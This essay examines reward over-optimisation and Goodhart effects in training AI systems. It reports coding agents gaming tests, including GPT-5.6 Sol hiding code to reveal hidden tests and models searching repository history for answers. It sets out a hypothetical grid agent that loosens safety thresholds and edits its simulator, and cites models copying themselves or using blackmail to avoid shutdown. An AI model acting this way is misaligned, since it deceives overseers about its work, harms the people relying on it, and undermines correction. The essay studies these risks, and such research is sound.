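Suppose 49.95% of the reference policy's answers are worth 0.2 and another 49.95% are worth 0.8, and the reward model scores these correctly. The remaining 0.1% are worthless, but the reward model scores them 1. The average error is only 0.001, and the correlation between score and value is 0.994.

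| β | Share of worthless answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 9.9% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | 97.8% | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The reward model is the same in every row, so a developer can't use its error on the training distribution to predict which row to expect. The outcome depends on how strongly training favours the rare answers. A developer could lower the average error tenfold by making the worthless answers ten times rarer, but a slightly weaker penalty would then cause the same damage.

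### Whether test accuracy predicts the trained policy

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the true reward. A lecture in RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed collection of answers, but during training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers. If the policy's answers differ substantially from the benchmark's, the benchmark figure may be misleading.

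Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. In the table above, that would move a policy from the row for 0.1 to the row for 0.05 and lower the true value from 0.79 to 0.72. *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that training is affected by the spread of a reward model's scores for one prompt as well as by the model's accuracy. If a model ranks answers correctly but scores them almost equally, training gets only a weak signal about which to prefer.

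How well reward model benchmarks predict results appears to depend on the method of optimisation. *RewardBench 2*, which covers 113 reward models, found that its benchmark strongly predicted performance in best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. This fits the difference in how far each method moves from the starting policy, since best-of-n can only pick from answers that policy already writes.

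*R-Align* (2026) compares generative reward models, which write out reasons for their choices, in reinforcement learning. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the average performance of the policy trained on it was only 0.366. The correlation was 0.947 with the F-Score, a stricter measure that also checks whether the stated reasons support the choice. The first correlation may be low partly because the reward models had similar accuracies, all between about 73% and 76%. *R-Align* advocates the F-Score, so the higher correlation needs independent confirmation.

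Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model that scored highest on the original RewardBench produced the weakest policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap", and claims that its own benchmark tracks policy quality significantly better than other benchmarks do.

### Reward bias substitution

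When developers find that a reward model favours an irrelevant feature, typically response length, they often correct the score for it. Lamparth and colleagues show that such a correction can shift optimisation pressure to another feature that correlates with the first, and call this reward bias substitution.

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores for length and confidence, with a weight of 1 on each, and both features follow a bell curve in the reference policy's answers. With β = 1, training shifts each feature's average by its own weight plus ρ times the other's weight, where ρ is the correlation between the two features in those answers. The developer then removes the weight on length.

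| ρ in the reference policy | Shift in confidence before the correction | Shift in confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.0 |

In the first row, longer answers tend to hedge more, so the reward for length kept confidence lower. Removing that reward more than doubles the shift towards confidence, although the weight on confidence hasn't changed. In the last row, the same correction reduces both biases.

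A fixed benchmark can't distinguish these rows, because the reward model and the benchmark answers are the same in all of them. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They classify corrections by what happens after the policy has been optimised:

| True reward | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| rises | successful correction | contaminated success |
| unchanged | no effect | neutral substitution |
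| falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

The theorem constructs four reference policies. The same correction gives a success with the first, a contaminated success with the second, a substitution with the third and an overcorrection with the fourth. Every score that depends only on the benchmark's answers is identical in the four cases, even if the score uses the true reward of each answer. A second theorem shows that developers can tell the outcomes apart if they evaluate the optimised policies' own answers and measure the other biases in them.

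Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on an 8-billion-parameter reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens of output. They ran training four times each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
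| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the deterioration. There is weaker evidence that it did so by redirecting pressure to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while factual accuracy fell by 15, and some of the lost accuracy might come directly from having less room to answer. The experiment still meets Lamparth and colleagues' definition of harmful substitution, which requires only that true reward falls and another bias changes.

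Length may also correlate with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 109 to 140). Penalising length could therefore replace verbosity with flattery, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

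They also re-tested two published corrections for length on five reward models, using best-of-n selection. One correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. That correlation pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was larger than their original length bias, whichever direction that had been. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers, four of them more strongly than before. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

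*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports similarly uneven results from reward corrections. One correlation between reward and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441, and three others did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting such biases. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, including two that did so only in their own re-tests. Another twelve reported a gain for the optimised policy but did not measure enough other biases to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure the optimised policy's true reward. Many of these corrections may have worked, but the published evidence doesn't show that they did.

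The recommended check covers only biases someone thinks to measure. RLHF Book reports that before OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic model in 2025, expert testers said it "felt off", but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy.

### Passing tests and correct code

Programming seems to avoid these problems because a computer can run the code and check the result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how developers turn past repairs of real software into training tasks. They take a change that a project accepted, separate the repair from the accompanying tests, and restore the software to its earlier state. An AI agent then attempts the repair, and its reward depends on whether the tests pass.

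Passing automated tests is only a correlate of correctness. Tests check a limited number of cases, so wrong code can pass and be rewarded during training. Correct code can also fail and be penalised. OpenAI found in an audit of coding benchmarks that project tests are sometimes written to check one particular change and reject other valid solutions.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, measured the first error on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, so METR expressed each model's approval rate as a percentage of that figure. On this adjusted scale, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and roughly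 half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on whether the target is code that works or code that a project would accept. METR points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

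*SpecBench* (2026) compares two sets of tests on longer programming tasks. The agent can see the first set, which checks features separately, but not the second, which checks them in combination. In a database task, for example, the visible tests cover three kinds of query individually, while the hidden tests can combine all three. The difference between the two pass rates grows with program size, and its 90th percentile rises by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code.

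*SpecBench* calls this difference the reward hacking gap, but an agent can also fail the hidden tests because of an honest mistake that the visible tests did not catch. *The Verification Horizon* uses the term "reward hacking" only when an agent actively exploits leaked information, for instance by finding the original fix on the internet.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen programming problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the later fix, inspected the underlying storage of its version-control system, and looked through the file system for newer source code or hidden tests. Gui argues that they learned to do this in training environments where the answer did leak. The attempts are consistent with this explanation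 but don't show that it is correct.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues left adversarial manipulation out of their curves because their models were too weak for it, and warned that the curves might not hold for sufficiently capable models. Tests are especially vulnerable to manipulation because an agent that finds an existing fix can copy it and get the full reward without solving the problem. A pass is much better evidence of skill in human developers, who seldom have a finished fix to copy.

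Cheating can also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A time horizon of ten hours means a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

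| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as success treats the proxy as the target. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems.

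### Watching the correlation during training

An obvious safeguard against a correlation breaking is to monitor it during training. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. They rewarded the model for the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, but not for being right. Separately, they recorded a true reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the model gave no answer in the required format. Their monitor calculated the correlation between the two rewards over a rolling window of 128 outputs.

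The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 separate questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the answer had to come last. Longer responses earned more reward, and as the model's responses grew, they reached the limit before giving an answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this effect from a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer, and they trained only one model, once.

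The rolling correlation stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.02. This showed that the proxy was unrelated to the true reward, but not that a correlation had broken down, because there was hardly any to begin with. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a reward with no positive correlation under the starting model would not count as a proxy. Measuring the correlation before training would have given the same warning.

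The small negative value means little, as Sahoo and Shenk recognise. With 128 independent outputs and no true correlation, about one window in twenty would give a value beyond ±0.17 by chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the model wrote eight responses to each question, so a window covers only 16 questions. By the end of training, only about 14 responses in a typical window would contain an answer, and the rest would have a true reward of zero.

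Even the true reward hid much of the damage. Before training, 50% of the answers were right and 40% were wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of about 0.04. Accuracy fell by 43 points but the true reward fell by only 0.06, because the scoring treats a missing answer as halfway between right and wrong.

Even a clear fall in the correlation would need careful interpretation, because in the earlier examples of selection with normal errors, the correlation fell while the target improved. A change in the mix of questions can also affect the correlation, if easy questions earn high scores on both measures.

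A steady correlation doesn't guarantee safety either. The formula subtracts each variable's average, so shifting a variable by the same amount for every output doesn't change the correlation. If training raised every output's proxy score by 2 and lowered every output's true value by 2, the correlation would stay the same. A monitor therefore has to track the two averages as well.

Sahoo and Shenk used two other measures, which also had problems. The first, the Regret Gap, subtracts a rescaled gain in true reward from the gain in proxy reward. They set the scale during the first 10% of training. This assumes that the two rewards rise together in that period, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero from the start. The second was meant to detect responses that merely look lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. It rose close to its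 maximum for nearly every response, so it could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

Computing a rolling correlation with the target requires the true reward for each output in the window. A developer who can obtain those rewards can also check the target's average directly, perhaps on a small sample. In this study, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 of 476 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. With so few questions, some of that decline could be chance, but it would have justified a closer look before training was a tenth complete.

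## Does imperfect correlation lead to catastrophe?

The damage described so far was limited, partly because someone could stop it. The CAST investigators stopped giving patients the drugs once the excess deaths became clear, and a developer who sees a model's accuracy fall can end its training. Some researchers argue that a capable enough AI system would do far greater damage by optimising an imperfect proxy, and that nobody would stop it in time. Their argument has five premises:

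1. Any objective that people can specify is a proxy for what they want.
2. The proxy matches the target only imperfectly.
3. A capable optimiser will reach outcomes where the match fails.
4. Those outcomes are disastrous, not just disappointing.
5. Nothing will stop the optimiser before it reaches them.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) defend all five for general-purpose AI. They argue that human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to write down in full. Even with a complete specification, they add, the trained system would not quite satisfy it, because a model of finite size can't represent every function, its training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best possible model.

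Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also start from the claim that preferences are too complex to codify. They use a formal model to argue that capably optimising almost any fixed objective about outcomes will end in disaster. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, trace the idea that such outcomes are disastrous to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2009 called human value "fragile". On this view, if you alter an accurate description of human values and optimise the world for the altered version, the result has little value by the original standard.

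The first two premises are fairly uncontroversial. Neth, who disputes other parts of the argument, agrees that a utility function covering everything people care about is usually too complicated to write down. But both premises hold for every correlated proxy, including the useful ones, so the argument depends on the other three.

### Reaching outcomes where the match fails

Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments showed that unrestrained training can find and exploit the errors that a past correlation leaves room for.

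Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the more guarded view that a positive correlation is limited evidence about what optimisation will do, but they deny that every proxy becomes harmful. If the proxy and the target use the same scale and never differ by more than ε for any available policy, the policy that maximises the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy can overstate the chosen policy's value by at most ε and understate the best policy's value by at most ε.

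A correlation can sometimes supply such a bound. Suppose every outcome the optimiser can choose made up at least a share p of past cases. The earlier limit on how far proxy and target can differ, √(2(1 − r)/p) standard deviations, then takes the place of ε, and the loss is at most twice that. These are the limits when r is 0.99:

| Share of past cases with the rarest available outcome | Largest possible error | Limit on the loss |
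|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| one in a million | 141 | 283 |
| never occurred | no limit | no limit |

An optimiser that chooses from a short list of familiar options therefore can't make a large mistake by using a highly correlated proxy. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code has far more options, and many of them will be unfamiliar.

An agent that has such an option won't necessarily take it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a trained system need not maximise the reward it was trained on. This also follows from Maier and colleagues' account of training, since the errors that stop a model from satisfying a good objective also stop it from fully maximising a bad one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters, which is not explicitly optimising anything. They leave it to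 future work to determine whether such a model behaves as if it were optimising something.

### From a lost correlation to a disaster

Writers on this subject use "catastrophic" for very different outcomes:

| Work | What counts as catastrophic |
|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | optimisation brings no gain in the target |
| Cross and colleagues | the target's expected value approaches the lowest value of any state |
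| Marklund and colleagues | the target's expected value falls below a safety threshold, set no higher than the status quo |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent loss of human influence |

A result about one of these may not support a claim about another. Maier and colleagues, for example, rely on the results about heavy-tailed errors described earlier. They argue that the error in a general-purpose system's objective can grow in many directions that the proxy does not constrain, so the error's tail is unlikely to be thinner than the target's. They conclude that harm from continued optimisation is a "plausible default".

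But as the earlier examples showed, even when the error has a very heavy tail, optimising the proxy pushes the target below its starting level only if large errors are more common where the target is low. Maier and colleagues also point out that nobody can measure the tail, because nobody can write down the target. Not being able to measure it is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy.

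Competition for resources is another possible source of harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used it to argue that optimising a subset proxy can make the outcome as bad as you like. Neth objects mainly to the compactness condition behind that claim, but still concludes that maximising a fixed proxy eventually does harm if Actual Balance holds. This harm can fall far short of catastrophe. In the earlier example where V is x + y and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, a world that starts at (2.2, 2.2) satisfies Actual Balance, but fully optimising x lowers V only from 4.4 to 4.25.

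Neth discusses correlates only in an appendix, but the objections to compactness are even more serious for correlates. A correlate that shares no features with the target can never satisfy the compactness condition. If V depends only on reading and the proxy only on buildings, letting the buildings decay without limit would neither lower V nor raise the school's costs, which compactness rules out.

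But such a proxy can do great harm even without compactness. If it competes with the target for resources, full optimisation drives every feature of V to its floor, so V ends at the lowest value it can take. A subset proxy at least preserves the valuable features it counts. Whether driving V to its floor is a catastrophe depends on how low the floor is and how much of the world the optimiser controls.

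An example from Marklund and colleagues shows how bad outcomes can become more likely at high proxy values. A coding agent maintains the software that runs an energy grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to prevent the shutdowns and edits the simulator so its code still passes.

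To use invented numbers, suppose overloads trigger 20 protective shutdowns on the grid each year, and each shutdown does 1 unit of harm. Without a shutdown, each overload would have a 1% chance of causing a blackout that does 1,000 units of harm. The agent could also improve its record by deleting outages from the log.

| What the agent does | Recorded outages a year | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|
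| nothing | 20 | 20 |
| deletes outages from the log | 0 | 20 |
| loosens the thresholds | 0.2 | 200 |

Deleting log entries and loosening the thresholds both break the link between recorded outages and cost, but only the second does harm, because it reduces outages by removing what protects the grid. Deleting entries leaves the cost unchanged, as long as nobody uses the log to plan repairs. An agent that cares only about the count would prefer to delete entries, so a developer who protects the log could push the agent towards loosening the thresholds.

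### Proxies that pass a test

Cross and colleagues study whether a test of the agent's values can exclude catastrophic proxies. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and people give each one a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of the states. If people give no state a value of 1, some catastrophic proxy passes this test once β allows a single error, because the agent could give the worst state a value of 1 and so rank it above all the others.

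Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If human operators had used the three safe settings equally often and caused a crash once in 1,000 cases, the correlation between the two columns would be 0.99. But an agent that maximised its own values would crash the trains.

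A catastrophic proxy needs more errors if people regard some states as perfect, because the agent must also undervalue all of those states. In a second model, where the world is continuous, Cross and colleagues find that catastrophic proxies exist however strict the test is. One of Neth's criticisms was that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that omit a feature. In a third model, Cross and colleagues address this by giving a condition under which a proxy can depend on every attribute of the target and still be catastrophic. This extends the argument to other kinds of proxy, but not to correlates based on entirely different features.

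These results prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. If the agent mistakenly assigned a random value between 0 and 1 to one randomly chosen setting of the junction, it would crash the trains only 2.5% of the time.

In a large world, random errors would rarely lead the agent to the very worst state. Suppose there are a million states, none worth more than 0.9 to people, and the agent gives random values to 1% of them. Some of those 10,000 states will almost certainly get a value above 0.9, so the agent will aim for one of them. That state's value to people will be that of a state picked at random, so whether such errors are catastrophic depends on how bad a random state is.

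### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues argue that a random outcome would be disastrous if a very capable agent had brought it about. They compare two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best an agent can do without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. They also use this value to represent the situation before anyone deploys the AI.
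- The primordial value is the best that a fully informed agent can achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to suit the output of an untrained neural network. In the cases they have in mind, this value is close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

Marklund and colleagues set the safety threshold between the two. If they are right about the gap, losing the correlation could be enough to cause a disaster, even if proxy and target don't compete for resources. In the earlier selection examples, a heavy-tailed error returned the target to its average over a reference distribution of ordinary cases. An agent that can bring about outcomes far outside that distribution could instead bring the target to its average over all those outcomes. But the large gap is an assumption, which they support with examples like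 the robots.

Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to keep the expected value at or above a threshold T. The agent knows how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer has to fix the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy then needs

bits ≥ (1/p) × [ T × log₂(T/m) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T)/(1 − m)) ]

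Here m is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward obtained in that baseline. The value of p is the highest chance, across outcomes, that a capable agent attains an outcome when it tries to, where each outcome's chance is averaged over the possible environments.

The simplest case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose p is one in 1,000 and the outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. Since nobody knows which one, the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in enough of the groups, and information about one group doesn't help with another. If T is 0.5 and m is 0.001, this takes about 4 bits per group.

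| m | p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| one in 1,000 | one in 1,000 | 4,000 bits |
| one in a million | one in a million | 9 million bits |
| one in a million | one in a billion | 9 billion bits |

A judgement about which of two answers is better carries at most one bit, so 9 million bits would require at least 9 million judgements. That is 90 times as many as Gao and colleagues used, but not obviously infeasible.

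Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger amounts. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs, so they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions. But the bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/m. With T at 0.5, it reaches a terabyte per group only if good outcomes are as rare as getting 16 trillion yes-or-no details all right by chance.

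The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's value reveals nothing about the others. This rules out generalisation, which is what makes a correlated proxy useful. A second theorem allows clusters of outcomes with the same value, and p is then the chance of attaining any outcome in the most attainable cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

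The argument works only if the clusters are narrow. If "the grid keeps running as it does now" is a single cluster, a capable agent can almost always attain it, so p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. A safe proxy may still need more information than that, but the theorem no longer shows that one is infeasible.

### Stopping the optimiser earlier

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the designer limits the agent. The limited agent starts with a random choice among the policies that look best to someone with no information. It then maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that random choice. For any amount of information above zero, some proxy with no more than that amount, combined with some λ, lets the agent do better on average than the contemporary value. The only condition is that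 the starting policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

For example, suppose two ways of running the grid look equally good, at 0.5 each, but one will turn out to be worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. A proxy that favours the better one 60% of the time contains only 0.03 bits of information about which is better, but an agent that follows it gets 0.52 on average. The theorem shows that a suitable λ exists, but not how to find it or how large the gain will be.

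Maier and colleagues call for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting a model's capacity so that it can't improve beyond a certain point. But nobody can confirm that such a limit comes before the point of harm without knowing where that point is. The methods in the earlier section on limiting optimisation avoid this problem only by assuming more, such as a trusted reference policy or an upper limit on the angle between proxy and target. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which also need a trusted distribution.

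Neth describes a less demanding approach called "chill optimization", which works for any kind of proxy. You optimise until the target starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. You only need to know whether the target is rising or falling. Neth warns that even this can be hard to tell, because the effects may be delayed or something else may have caused the change.

The energy grid shows how serious a delay can be. After the agent loosens the thresholds, each year has an 82% chance of passing without a blackout. In such a year, the company would see its costs fall from 20 to 0 and would have no reason to stop.

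Another approach is to keep correcting the objective. Marklund and colleagues' information bound applies only to a reward the designer fixes in advance. They suggest an agent could instead ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the designer's reactions as it works.

Stopping or correcting an AI system also requires its cooperation, or at least control over it. Maier and colleagues expect capable agents to resist, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. They cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Neth notes that it is unclear how much of this behaviour is role-play. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an incentive to resist in an idealised model doesn't show that a trained system will act on it, or that it would succeed if it did. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers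 dispute whether capable agents must develop goals such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

### What each side would have to show

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to identify the mechanism, explain how the system's deployment lets it do serious damage, and show why the safeguards would fail. They say that anyone predicting extinction or permanent loss of control also has to show why people could not recover. For a correlated proxy, identifying the mechanism means finding something the system could do that raises the proxy and does great harm. It also requires evidence that the system would search for such actions and take them, instead of repeating what it did in training.

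A high correlation between proxy and target doesn't show that a system is safe, because the agent at the railway junction had one. A record of harmless reward hacking isn't enough either. Marklund and colleagues agree that most known examples are benign and that designers can usually fix a fault once they find it, but they worry that there are too many possible faults to find in advance.

A convincing case for safety must show that the proxy's error is small for every action the system can take, that the system can't take the harmful actions, or that someone would notice the harm and stop it in time. The evidence has to come from the particular deployment. For the grid, the relevant facts would include whether the agent has permission to change the safety thresholds and whether an engineer reviews each change before it takes effect.
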